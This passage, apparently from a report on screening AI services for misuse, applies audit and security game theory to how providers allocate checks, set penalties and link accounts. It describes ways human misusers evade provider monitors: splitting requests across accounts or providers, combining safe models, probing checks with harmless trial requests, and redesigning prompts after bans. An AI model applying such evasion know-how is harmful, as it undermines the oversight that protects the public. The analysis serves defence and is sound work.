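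Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. For a provider that only wants to prevent harm, an early flag is better than a missed attack. But early flags are often based on preparatory steps that a harmless user might also take, so a reviewer has little evidence to judge. One of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected came before the conversation contained anything harmful. The monitors also responded to talk of harm that never happened. When the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful, monitors that rated its actions still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts on most models.

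Even these timing results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool outputs, and other models placed the labels that mark where the window starts. The benchmark covers single conversations, not projects that run across sessions or accounts, and the main results don't include an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

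### Reading, storage and privacy

In a conversation of 100 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every step reads the equivalent of 5,050 messages, compared with 100 for a monitor that reads each message once. The memory-based monitors avoid most of this rereading by selecting a few items.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If half of Isak and Dressman's scenarios were harmless, their figures imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about six of 168, or 3.6%. Among 200,000 accounts, that rate would produce about 7,100 false alarms a day, more than the 4,000 records the provider in the example can read. At the Oxford benchmark's limit of 10%, there would be 20,000. These flags are too unreliable to justify closing accounts automatically, but the provider can use them to sort accounts into classes and then pick records at random for review.

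Disk space is cheap, since a million exchanges of 4,000 characters take up about 4 gigabytes. Privacy is a harder problem. Pooling requires the provider to keep what people wrote after their conversations end, including medical and legal questions from users who have done nothing wrong, and others might see that text. Pramod and colleagues themselves describe a monitor as a form of surveillance.

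Promises about storage are also hard to verify. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* reports that the security researcher HD Moore put about two million unique fake credentials into ordinary-looking prompts and sent them to AI services. Somebody misused the credentials in three cases, although the services said they stored no customer data. Three may be an undercount, because the experiment could detect only leaks that somebody acted on. A system like Magnet can reduce the exposure by keeping its ticks and deleting the text, but then a reviewer has nothing to read when an account is flagged.

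### Several accounts

All this assumes that each person uses one account. If the attacker in the earlier example sends each of his five parts from a different account, every record contains a single part and recognition falls back to 10%. At 30% coverage, the attempt then passes 86% of the time instead of 76%. Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who doesn't do this, and suggest linking accounts through details that are harder to multiply than user names, such as payment cards, devices and internet addresses. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues add that providers could check identities as banks do, and that switching between accounts may itself look unusual.

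Resold access also makes it harder to tell which requests belong to the same project. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service with 881 registered users that sent customers' requests to Claude through a shared pool of accounts. The record of one such account may combine several strangers' questions into what looks like a single project. A customer's project may also be spread over several accounts without the customer trying to split it up.

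Providers can link accounts when the volume is large enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, aiming to train their own models on its answers. A typical prompt looked harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic connected accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in one campaign, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

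Those accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that a later campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts. Copying a model takes this kind of volume, which also makes the copying detectable. Someone who needs five answers leaves no such pattern, so these cases are weak evidence that a provider could connect that person's accounts.

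### Several providers

An attacker can also divide a project among companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that combining two models produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code and manipulative posts at much higher rates than using either alone, even when each was safe by itself. A developer that tests or monitors only its own model would miss this.

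Under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share jailbreaks, indicators of attack and information about possible threat actors. The forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have shared such information and announces a pilot with companies outside the forum. Anthropic also passes on intelligence from the cases it disrupts, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). This can help a provider recognise an actor or a method that another company has already identified. But to reassemble a project from parts that each looked harmless, companies would have to pool their users' ordinary requests, which would intrude much further on their privacy. Even then, the pool would lack any part that the attacker gave to an open-weight model on his own computer.

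## Penalties, deterrence and misusers who go elsewhere

In the basic game, an attacker who fails loses only the attempt, so he always attacks. Suppose instead that he also incurs a penalty $P$ if the provider catches him, and that he can stay out and get zero. $P$ is measured in the same units as the harm values and covers everything he loses, such as his account, his money or, if the provider reports him to the police, his freedom.

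### The coverage that deters

An attempt in a class with harm value $v$ and coverage $c$ now brings the attacker $v(1-c) - Pc$ on average. He does no better than by staying out once

$$c \ge \frac{v}{v+P}.$$

With a penalty of 30, the defender has to check 25% of H (the pathogen questions), 16.7% of M (the questions about breaking into networks) and 3.2% of L (everything else) to deter every attempt. That takes about 47,400 checks a day, 29,000 of them on L because it is so large. With a penalty of 90, about 16,900 checks are enough. The provider in the running example has 20,000 checks, so it can deter every attempt only if the penalty is at least 75.5, about seven and a half times what a successful pathogen request is worth to a misuser.

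The table also shows what the 20,000 checks achieve with smaller penalties. When two classes are equally attractive to the attacker, the attacker is assumed to choose the one that is better for the defender, which the defender can bring about by moving a few checks.

| Penalty | Checks needed to deter every attempt | Attacker's choice with 20,000 checks | Harm per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | H or M | 5.22 |
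| 10 | 121,800 | M | 5.00 |
| 20 | 68,000 | M | 4.93 |
| 30 | 47,400 | L | 1.00 |
| 90 | 16,900 | No attempt | 0 |

Harm barely changes until the penalty reaches about 22. At that point, 20,000 checks make H and M less attractive than L, so the attacker chooses L, where he does little damage. Most of the benefit of a penalty therefore comes at levels far below the one needed to deter everyone.

Checks that miss some misuse raise the coverage needed to deter it. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models an inspector whose audits find a violation with probability $d$. With his payoffs, the coverage that deters in a single period is $v/[d(v+P)]$, so checks that catch half of the misuse they examine have to be twice as frequent as checks that catch all of it. If $d$ is too low, even checking every request doesn't deter. For a disguise that the checks catch 30% of the time,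 the penalty has to be at least 23 before any amount of checking deters an attacker in H.

The formula also assumes that the defender keeps to the coverage it announced. When deterrence works, the checks find nothing, and a manager who sees months of empty results may cut them. Without commitment, some violations remain, as in the earlier inspection example. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the standard game, in which a harsher penalty lowers the inspection rate (doubling the penalty halves it) but not the share of people who offend, because that share depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards.

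Deterrence also depends on people believing that checks happen. In Lukyanov's model, a firm doesn't know whether its inspector works normally or lacks the capacity to audit often, and it learns from the audits it does or doesn't receive. Suppose a working inspector audits 40% of the time, a constrained one audits 10% of the time, and the firm starts out 80% sure that its inspector is a working one. After four periods without an audit, the firm is only 44% sure, and the audit rate it expects has fallen from 34% to 23%. If it takes an expected rate of 25% to deter the firm, it now violates, even if its inspector is a working one that still audits 40% of the time. Users of an AI service have less information than Lukyanov's firm, since they rarely know whether a request that went through was checked. A provider that never makes its enforcement visible should not count on its true coverage to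 deter misuse.

### Why account bans are weak penalties

Closing the account is the penalty a provider can impose on its own, and the owner loses only what the account is worth to him. A company that has built its product on the model has a lot to lose, but someone who opened an account this morning to ask one question loses only the price of another account.

He can also keep trying. If a replacement account costs $r$ and the attacker continues until a request gets through, he loses $c/(1-c)$ accounts on average, and his expected payoff is

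$$v - r\,\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The attacker's expected payoff reaches zero at $c = v/(v+r)$, the same threshold as before with the replacement cost as the penalty. Below that threshold, the checks only delay attackers instead of stopping a share of them. Suppose a new account costs 0.1, a hundredth of the value of success in H. At the original coverage of 47.8%, the attacker loses about 0.9 accounts on average and expects a payoff of 9.91. The expected harm is the full 10 instead of 5.22.

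The equalising rule is the wrong plan against such an attacker because it spreads the checks over both classes and stops him in neither. Checking 99% of H, which takes about 19,800 of the 20,000 checks, makes him give up on pathogen questions and leaves him with 6 from M.

A provider can raise the cost of replacing a banned account with the same account links and identity checks that help against split requests. A ban also takes away later opportunities for misuse, which in Lukyanov's model is part of what an attacker loses when he is detected. That loss may persuade him to wait until checking is lighter. If coverage stays constant, it can't make him give up, because giving up would mean losing those opportunities anyway.

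The number of bans is weak evidence of deterrence. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, up from 690,000 in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2025). The increase could come from more users, better detection or the same people returning, and the company also enforces rules unrelated to dangerous requests, such as limits on which regions it serves. Some offenders do return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that reappeared after the company had disrupted it. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

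### Choosing the penalty as well as the checks

A provider could make its penalties harsher, but this would also harm innocent users. If 1% of deep checks wrongly flag a harmless request, a provider that runs 20,000 checks a day would punish about 200 innocent people daily. Others may avoid legitimate questions for fear of a ban.

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, add such a cost to the security game. Their example is a hospital that audits which patient records its employees open. High fines discourage snooping but create a fearful workplace, which costs the hospital productivity. The defender chooses the probability $p_t$ of auditing each target and also a punishment rate $x$ between 0 and 1. If the attacker strikes target $t$, he expects

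$$p_t\,\bigl(U_a^c(t) - x\bigr) + (1-p_t)\,U_a^u(t),$$

and the defender expects

$$p_t\,U_d^c(t) + (1-p_t)\,U_d^u(t) - ax.$$

The defender pays $ax$ whether or not it catches anyone. A dummy target with payoffs of zero represents the choice not to offend.

As in the ordinary game, the defender solves one problem for each target the attacker might choose and keeps the best solution. But the attacker's payoff now contains the product of two unknowns, $p_t$ and $x$, so these problems are no longer linear programs. They become linear again for any fixed $x$, so the defender could search for the best $x$ by trying different values. This search is difficult because the defender's payoff can improve, worsen and improve again as $x$ grows.

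In the running example, the defender's loss, which combines harm and the burden of imposing penalties, falls, rises and then falls again as the penalty increases. If each unit of penalty adds 0.01 to the loss, the total is 5.13 for a penalty of 20, 1.22 for 22, 1.69 for 70 and 0.76 for 76. A local search that started near 22 would stop there and miss the lower loss at 76. If each unit adds 0.05, a penalty of 22 is best, and if it adds more than about 0.19, the defender should impose no penalty.

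Blocki and colleagues show that a version of the equalising rule still holds at the optimum. They sort the targets by attractiveness and try each cut-off between audited and unaudited targets. For each cut-off, only $x$ remains unknown, and they find its best value from the roots of a polynomial. The method runs in polynomial time and gets as close to the optimum as the defender wants. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, each with the expertise or authority to audit only some targets.

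### When many people offend at once

Unlike a single attacker, a large group of attackers can affect how thinly checks are spread. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models a large population of people who claim benefits and may lie about what they qualify for. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. If the announcement leaves several equilibria possible, the model uses the one worst for the agency.

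In one of their examples, half the people qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Someone who falsely claims the higher payment pays a penalty of 4 if audited. At an audit rate of $p$, lying yields $2 - 4p$ on average and honesty yields 1, so lying is better when the audit rate is below 25%. Just below that rate, everyone claims the higher payment and the agency's payoff is about 0.25 per person. Just above it, everyone is honest and the payoff is about 1.88. At exactly 25%, people are indifferent and, by assumption, all lie, so no audit rate is exactly optimal and the agency should audit slightly more than 25%. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve the audit rate without changing anyone's incentives.

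The longer version of *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* adds a fixed audit budget, so whether lying pays depends on how many other people lie. Suppose the agency in the example can audit one claim for every five people. If everyone is honest, only half the people claim the higher payment, so the agency can audit 40% of those claims and lying doesn't pay. If everyone lies, the same budget covers only 20% of the claims, and lying does pay. Either outcome can therefore persist. The paper proves that, in this example, no audit policy can rule out universal lying until the budget covers a quarter of the population.

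In ordinary AI traffic, however, misuse is too rare to dilute the checks. Twenty attackers among the 20,000 daily requests in H would not change coverage. The result applies better to programmes that give vetted users more access. If false applications for such a programme became common, each one would face a lower chance of investigation, which would encourage more of them.

### Crackdowns

When people are deterred only if their chance of being caught is high enough, spreading checks evenly over everyone can deter nobody. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) illustrates this with 100 citizens, half of whom never commit a crime and half of whom commit one unless they are certain that the police will catch them. The police can check 50 people. If they check people at random, each faces a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential criminals offend.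 Half the citizens have brown eyes, a trait unrelated to crime. If the police instead announce that they will check every brown-eyed citizen and nobody else, the brown-eyed citizens commit no crimes, and the crime rate falls from 50% to 25%.

Such crackdowns help only if, over some range of coverage, each additional check deters more people than the one before. If each additional check always deters fewer, equal checking is best. Police who want to minimise crime provably never need more than two levels of coverage, because a mixture of two already achieves the lowest average crime rate that the budget allows.

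In an AI version, suppose an attacker can only ask pathogen questions, the penalty is 10, and the provider has 5,000 checks for the 20,000 requests in H. That is enough to cover 25% of them, but deterring the attacker takes 50%.

- If the provider checks 25% of all requests in H, it deters nobody, and each attacker does expected harm of 7.5.
- If it announces that it will check 50% of the requests from a randomly chosen half of the accounts and none from the rest, it deters half the attackers. The others do harm of 10, for an average of 5.

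The second plan fails completely if attackers can get accounts in the unchecked half, because they would all do so and the average harm would be 10. Eeckhout and colleagues stress this condition, and chose eye colour because people can't easily change it. Account numbers are a poor substitute. A crackdown suits groups that people can't leave, such as holders of verified identities at particular institutions. It doesn't help between H and M when the same attacker would accept either.

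Eeckhout and colleagues study speed control in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. Between 2000 and 2003, the police announced in newspapers, on the radio and online which section of motorway they would monitor more heavily and in which six-hour period. The announcements rotated fairly mechanically and had no apparent connection with how much people sped in a given place. The data cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. By comparing speeding with and without an announcement, the researchers estimated how much additional checks deter speeding. They concluded that the value of the lives saved by more enforcement was close to its cost.

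A provider that used crackdowns could measure deterrence in the same way, as long as it also checked a few requests in the other group. It could then estimate how misuse responds to coverage, which it can't do with records from a single policy.

### Offenders who change their method

An attacker who is caught may also learn what to change. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that profits from harmful conduct. Once detected and sanctioned, the firm can pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. Because the sanctions are limited, the game has three kinds of equilibrium: the firm complies from the start, stops doing harm once the regulator recognises the violation, or redesigns the violation repeatedly.

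A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces the three outcomes. Suppose a working method brings the offender 1 a day, the monitor recognises it with probability $q$ each day, the sanction is 5 and a redesign costs 15. A method then earns $1/q$ on average before the monitor recognises it. The offender violates only if this exceeds the sanction of 5, and he redesigns if it exceeds 20, the combined cost of the sanction and a redesign.

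| Daily chance of recognition | Offender's choice | Harmful days a year | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Redesigns every time | 365 | 4 |
| 4% | Redesigns every time | 365 | 15 |
| 6% | Stops when recognised | about 17 | 1 |
| 25% | Complies | 0 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues' main result is that, below a threshold, more intensive AI monitoring may add to the workload without reducing total harm, while above it the offender stops redesigning. In the example, the threshold is a 5% chance of recognition, so raising that chance from 1% to 4% quadruples the number of cases and prevents no harm. If the offender can also use AI to lower the redesign cost, the threshold rises. Cutting that cost from 15 to 5 moves the threshold to 10%, so a monitor with a 6% chance of recognition no longer prevents harm.

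An AI provider is in a worse position than the cases in the table. Its usual sanction is a ban, and the offender's redesign may be only a new phrasing that another model writes in seconds. With a sanction of 0.1 and a redesign cost of 2, the provider would have to recognise each new method within about two days on average to make redesign unprofitable, and no probability of recognition, however high, would make the offender comply from the start. How quickly the provider notices new methods and retrains its checks then matters more than how many known methods it blocks.

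Human review can also lower the chance that a violation is recognized. Jin and colleagues find that when there are too few people to confirm the alarms, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 alarms a day. If a monitor raises 200, of which 10 are real, they find 5 violations on average. If a more sensitive monitor raises 800, of which 20 are real, they find 2.5.

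Their paper is theoretical and concerns companies under regulation, where the offender is known and still exists after the sanction. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* extends the argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, which are closer to AI misuse. A simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) gives some support to the idea that more checking works poorly against offenders who adapt. Raising the audit probability from 12% to 16% left consumer harm at 0.196 on the paper's scale, whereas rules that adapted to gaming reduced it to 0.177 at the original 12%. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed a guardrail based on outcomes. Even with the adaptive rules, 80% of behaviour consisted of strategies at the edge of what the rules allowed.

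Penalties can increase the behaviour they target. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) study writers who are penalised if a detector flags their text as written by AI. A writer can use AI less, or edit the text until it passes. Jagadeesan et al. prove that some writers use AI more under the detector, because editing out the AI's style also removes flaws that had limited their use of it. Similarly, an attacker who builds a tool to disguise his questions might then find it worthwhile to ask more of them.

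### Displacement to other models

An attacker who gives up on one provider may switch to another company's service or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware without a provider watching. Let $w$ be his payoff from the other model, minus the trouble of switching. He leaves once every class brings him less than $w$, and he then does harm of $w$ with the other model, so the provider's checks can prevent only the harm above $w$.

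| Payoff elsewhere | Harm without checks | Harm with 20,000 checks | Checks that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.22 | 20,000 |
| 7 | 10 | 7.00 | 6,000 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.00 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 0 |

With this budget, an alternative worth less than 5.22 to the attacker makes no difference, because the attacker still prefers the provider's model. A better alternative makes some of the checks useless.

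Having another model to turn to also makes attackers easier to drive off the service. With a penalty, they leave a class when coverage reaches $(v-w)/(v+P)$. If the penalty $P$ is 30 and the other model offers $w = 3$, about 10,200 checks are enough, compared with 47,400 when attackers have nowhere else to go. The provider would then see no misuse, but each attacker would still do harm of 3 elsewhere, and the provider couldn't tell from its own records whether attackers had stopped or moved to another model.

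Most public evidence on displacement comes from cases that AI companies choose to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. The Russian operation that returned in 2025 used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. People who already work with several models can switch between them with little effort.

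A refusal may not stop an operation. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described. This evidence does not show which tools, if any, replaced the refused help.

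### Whether screening is still worthwhile

The case against screening is that a determined misuser can download an open-weight model, so the checks mainly burden harmless users. This argument is good wherever $w$ is close to $v$. Romance scams, for example, were common long before AI, so a scammer who loses access to every model can still write the messages himself. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the threat actors it saw were using its models to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive capability from them. If so, blocking them mainly slows them down. But OpenAI was judging only the misuse it had caught with the models of 2025, so its finding is weak evidence about what a more capable model would add.

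The argument fails where the provider's model is much better than anything an attacker can use unchecked. If an open-weight model would give an attacker 2 in H instead of 10, checks can prevent up to 8 per attacker, which is more than the full value of success in M. The argument also fails for careless misusers, who never learn what the provider checks and so have no reason to move.

A company's checks are worth more when its competitors screen too. Suppose two providers offer equally capable models. If one runs 20,000 checks and the other runs none, the attacker uses the second, and the first provider's checks prevent nothing. If both run 20,000 checks on similar traffic, the harm falls to 5.22. A company that considers only what it can achieve alone will therefore undervalue its checks. An equally capable open-weight model would cancel the reduction in harm, and no provider could restore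 it with more checks.

Displacement is also a reason to move checks between classes. Suppose half the attackers want only pathogen help, which is worth 2 to them from another model, and half want only help with breaking into networks, which is worth 5 from that model. Covering more than 80% of H achieves nothing, because by then the pathogen attackers have left, and the same happens with the network attackers above 16.7% of M. The best use of 20,000 checks is 16,000 in H and 4,000 in M, which leaves an average harm of 3.85, compared with 5.22 under the equalising rule. The provider can estimate the two values of $w$ by giving the same harmful tasks to the best downloadable models and grading the answers, and it has to repeat the test whenever a better model appears.

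## What attackers know and how well they choose

The equalising rule gives the lowest worst-case harm against an attacker who knows the coverage of every class and always picks his best option. Few misusers fit that description. Most have never read anything about a provider's checks, and Pita, Yang and colleagues point out in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* that human attackers may not choose the best option for themselves. The best coverage is often the same even if the attacker cannot see it, but it can change if he chooses badly.

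### Coverage when the attacker cannot see it

In the earlier example where success was worth 7 to the attacker in H (pathogen questions) and 8 in M (questions about breaking into networks), the defender's best commitment covered 11.1% of H and 22.2% of M. This is also the only stable coverage if both sides choose at the same time, so that the attacker can't see the coverage before choosing. If the defender covered more than 11.1% of H, the attacker would ask only in M, and the defender would want to move checks there. If the defender covered less, the attacker would ask only in H, and the defender would want to move checks to H.

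The defender does lose less when the attacker can see the coverage. In simultaneous play, the attacker has to choose H 13% of the time and M 87% of the time, or the defender would shift its checks. The defender then loses 5.22 on average. If the attacker can see the coverage, the defender can steer him into choosing M by moving a few checks, and it loses 4.67.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) prove in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that every optimal commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game if two conditions hold. The attacker must strike only one target, and any resource that can cover a group of targets together must also be able to cover any part of that group. If the simultaneous game has several equilibria, the defender can play its strategy from any of them without knowing which one the attacker is playing. When the resources are identical and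 each can cover any single target, the best coverage is also unique, except in the borderline case where a fully covered target is still as good for the attacker as his best option. Deep checks on single requests meet all these conditions.

The second condition can fail when one check covers several targets. In an example from the same paper, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker is interested only in targets 1 and 2. The defender gets at least 9 if the attacker strikes target 1, even when it is unguarded, but at most −2 if he strikes target 2. If the attacker can see the coverage, the defender guards the first pair only half the time, because guarding it more would push him to target 2, and the defender gets 9.5. If he can't see the coverage, the defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, so it guards the first pair all the time. The attacker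 then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

The defender could avoid this by having the guard protect target 2 and ignore target 1, but attackers may not believe the guard would do this. Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of an air marshal who would have to do nothing during a hijacking on one leg of a trip. Similarly, nobody would believe a reviewer who read a whole account but promised to overlook misuse in half of it.

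The theory works less well for attackers who make several attempts. Suppose the defender can check one of three targets and the attacker strikes two. Target 1 is so sensitive that the defender loses 11 from a strike there if it is unguarded and 10 even if it is guarded. The attacker gains 3 there if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded. At each of the other two targets, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 2 if the target is unguarded, and neither gains or loses anything if it is guarded.

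- If he sees the coverage, the defender guards target 1 two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. That is just enough to send him to targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses 5.
- If he doesn't see it, guarding target 1 cannot influence him, and it saves only 1 when he strikes there. The defender divides its check between the other two targets. He always strikes target 1 and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5.

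Here the check on target 1 helps only because the attacker knows about it. In tests on random games with ten targets, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the best commitment was often not an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game when the attacker could strike two or three targets. With one strike and guards who had to cover fixed groups of targets, this happened in fewer than 6% of games. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, as in the running example, the best commitment is always an equilibrium strategy, however many attempts the attacker makes.

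The same researchers also model a defender who thinks the attacker sees its coverage with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. If the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, it remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is. A provider in that position doesn't need to estimate how many misusers can see its coverage. This assumes that misusers who can't see it work out the equilibrium, which requires them to know what the defender cares about, while those who can see it need to know only their own payoffs.

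### Keeping the policy secret or announcing it

Real misusers without information are more likely to guess. If they assume that the provider checks every request with the same probability, they will all ask in H, where success is worth most. A provider that secretly checks every request in H then stops them all.

If some attackers know the truth, they ask in M and do harm of 6. The average harm is then 6 times the share of informed attackers, compared with 5.22 from every attacker under the equalising rule. On these assumptions the secret policy is better as long as fewer than 87% of attackers are informed, which is a strong argument for secrecy. But this assumes each attacker tries only once. An attacker who fails in H learns from it, and if he tries M next he does harm of 6.

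The provider can also exploit an attacker's partial knowledge. COBRA, an earlier method for planning against human attackers, accounts for anchoring, the tendency of people with little evidence to stay close to a first guess. Suppose an attacker's estimate of each class's coverage lies halfway between the truth and an equal 2% everywhere. The provider can then cover almost 82% of H before the attacker stops preferring it, and the harm falls to about 1.8. If the attacker is fully informed, he chooses M instead and the harm is 5.73. The equalising rule gives a harm of 5.22 in both cases, because an attacker's beliefs can only move him between H and M, which are equally good for him, or into L, which is worse for him.

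Penalties reverse the argument, because announcing the coverage would deter an attacker who underestimates it. With a penalty of 90, about 16,900 checks were enough to deter every attempt, with coverage of 10% in H. But an attacker who believes that the provider checks only 2% of requests expects a payoff of 10 × 0.98 − 90 × 0.02 = 8.0, so he attacks. He succeeds 90% of the time and does harm of 9.0 on average.

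A provider that relies on punishment should therefore publish its coverage, or at least make its enforcement visible, while one that relies only on interception can say nothing. Both should keep secret which requests are drawn for screening. Attackers don't need to know the coverage precisely for an announcement to work. The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that commitment to a fixed action can lose its value when the other side observes it with errors, but Korzhyk and colleagues report that, in the debate that followed, the advantage of commitment held up for randomised strategies.

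### Trial runs

An attacker can also learn about the checks by sending something harmless through them. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) applied this idea to CAPPS, the system that rated US airline passengers. The government kept the profile secret, but passengers could tell when the system had flagged them because staff unpacked their bags or questioned them.

In the method the paper describes, a terrorist cell sends a member on an ordinary flight with nothing illegal on him. If staff single him out, the cell tries another member. It continues until it finds someone who passes several times without being flagged, then sends him on the real attack. The profile may be accurate for most members, but the cell needs only one whom the profile misses. The 9/11 hijackers did something similar. According to a Newsweek report that the paper cites, they flew the same routes at the same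 times in the weeks before the attack.

Chakrabarti and Strauss suppose that an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches a terrorist 75% of the time and the ordinary metal detector 25% of the time, figures they chose arbitrarily. If the airport picks the 8% at random, it catches

$$0.08 \times 0.75 + 0.92 \times 0.25 = 29\%$$

of terrorists, whatever they do beforehand. If it uses the profile for 6% and picks only 2% at random, a member who is sure to escape the profile faces only the random searches, and the airport catches 26%.

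A terrorist cell can't be certain after a few trial flights that a member won't be flagged, because who gets flagged depends on the other passengers. One simulation covered 7,000 attacks for each number of trial flights, with 75 other passengers on each flight and several assumptions about how well the profile separates terrorists from everyone else. After four trial flights without a flag, the profile did worse than random search, and after six it was useless. These results hardly changed even when the profile was very accurate.

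The airport loses at most three percentage points to this method, so the case against profiling is weaker than the number of flights suggests. It matters more that a profile can quickly lose its whole advantage. The simulation depends on a passenger's rating staying much the same from one flight to the next, and on the cell having enough members to choose from.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006) respond in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* that a trial run may also show an attacker that his chances are poor. In their example, a terrorist acting alone attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Ordinary screening stops him 20% of the time and extra screening 85% of the time. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him.

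- Without a trial run, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%, or 41%. He attacks.
- With a trial run, there is a 60% chance that he finds out he is flagged. His chance of success would then be 15%, so he gives up. Otherwise he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. His overall chance is 0.4 × 80%, or 32%.

The example is correct, but it depends heavily on the terrorist acting alone. With the same figures and a cell of two members whom the profile rates independently, the chance that at least one escapes flagging is 64%, and the cell's overall chance of success after trial runs rises to 51%. For a pair, trial runs backfire only if the profile flags between about 81% and 85% of terrorists. Below that range, trial runs help the cell. Above it, the cell would not attack without trial runs.

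Martonosi and Barnett also doubt that cells have unlimited members with independent ratings, since intelligence services may recognise that the members belong together. AI accounts are much easier to obtain than recruits, so the pessimistic case is the more realistic one for a provider. Linking accounts by payment method or device therefore matters, because it makes their ratings depend on each other.

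In both papers, improving the screening that everyone gets helps more than improving the profile. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's example, raising the metal detector's detection rate from 25% to 40% raises the random system's overall detection rate from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett find that deterrence can amplify such gains. They assume that ordinary screening catches 20% of terrorists, that extra screening catches 50%, and that the profile flags half of them, so the airport stops 35% of attempts. They also assume that the lowest chance of success a group will accept is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%. Stopping 40% of attempts instead of 35% then cuts the overall probability of a successful attack from 52% to 42%. This 10-point drop is twice the gain in detection because fewer groups attempt an attack. For an AI provider, the equivalent of the metal detector is the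 lightweight classifier that screens every request.

### Fresh draws and fixed rules

How much an attacker learns from a trial run depends on how the provider chooses which requests to check. Suppose he can tell when his request has had a deep check, for instance from a delay. The provider covers 47.8% of H, as the equalising rule requires, and can do so in two ways.

The defender can choose 47.8% of accounts once and check everything they send in H. An attacker then sends a harmless pathogen question from a new account. If the answer comes back without a delay, he knows the account is unchecked and sends the real request, which does the full harm of 10. He needs 1.9 accounts on average to find an unchecked one.

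It can instead make a new random draw for every request. Earlier draws then don't help the attacker predict the next one, and the real request faces a 47.8% chance of a check however many trials he runs. The expected harm stays at 5.22. With 100 trials the attacker could estimate the coverage of H to within about five percentage points, but the equalising rule already assumes that he knows it.

Many policies combine fixed and random checks. Suppose the provider always checks 30% of the accounts that ask in H and checks requests from the rest at random. If total coverage is 47.8%, each request from the rest has a 25.5% chance of being checked. An attacker who sends one trial request and sees no delay learns that he is in the second group, and the expected harm rises to 7.45. Only the random checks help against an attacker who can run trials. An account rating that changes slowly has the same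 weakness as a fixed list.

If a refused request can be resent from the same account, a fresh draw each time means it will soon get through. The provider should therefore keep each draw independent but record what checks find, so that detected misuse still counts against the account's later requests.

Attackers learn less from harmless trials on an AI service than at an airport, where travelers notice when their bags are searched. A provider can run the deep check while the model writes its answer, and if the check finds nothing wrong, the user may see no sign of it. The attacker then has to send real misuse to learn anything, and may lose the account by doing so.

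### Attackers who make mistakes

An attacker who knows the coverage may still misjudge which option is best. Economists often describe such behavior with quantal response, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, give the probability that the attacker chooses option $i$ as

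$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}},$$

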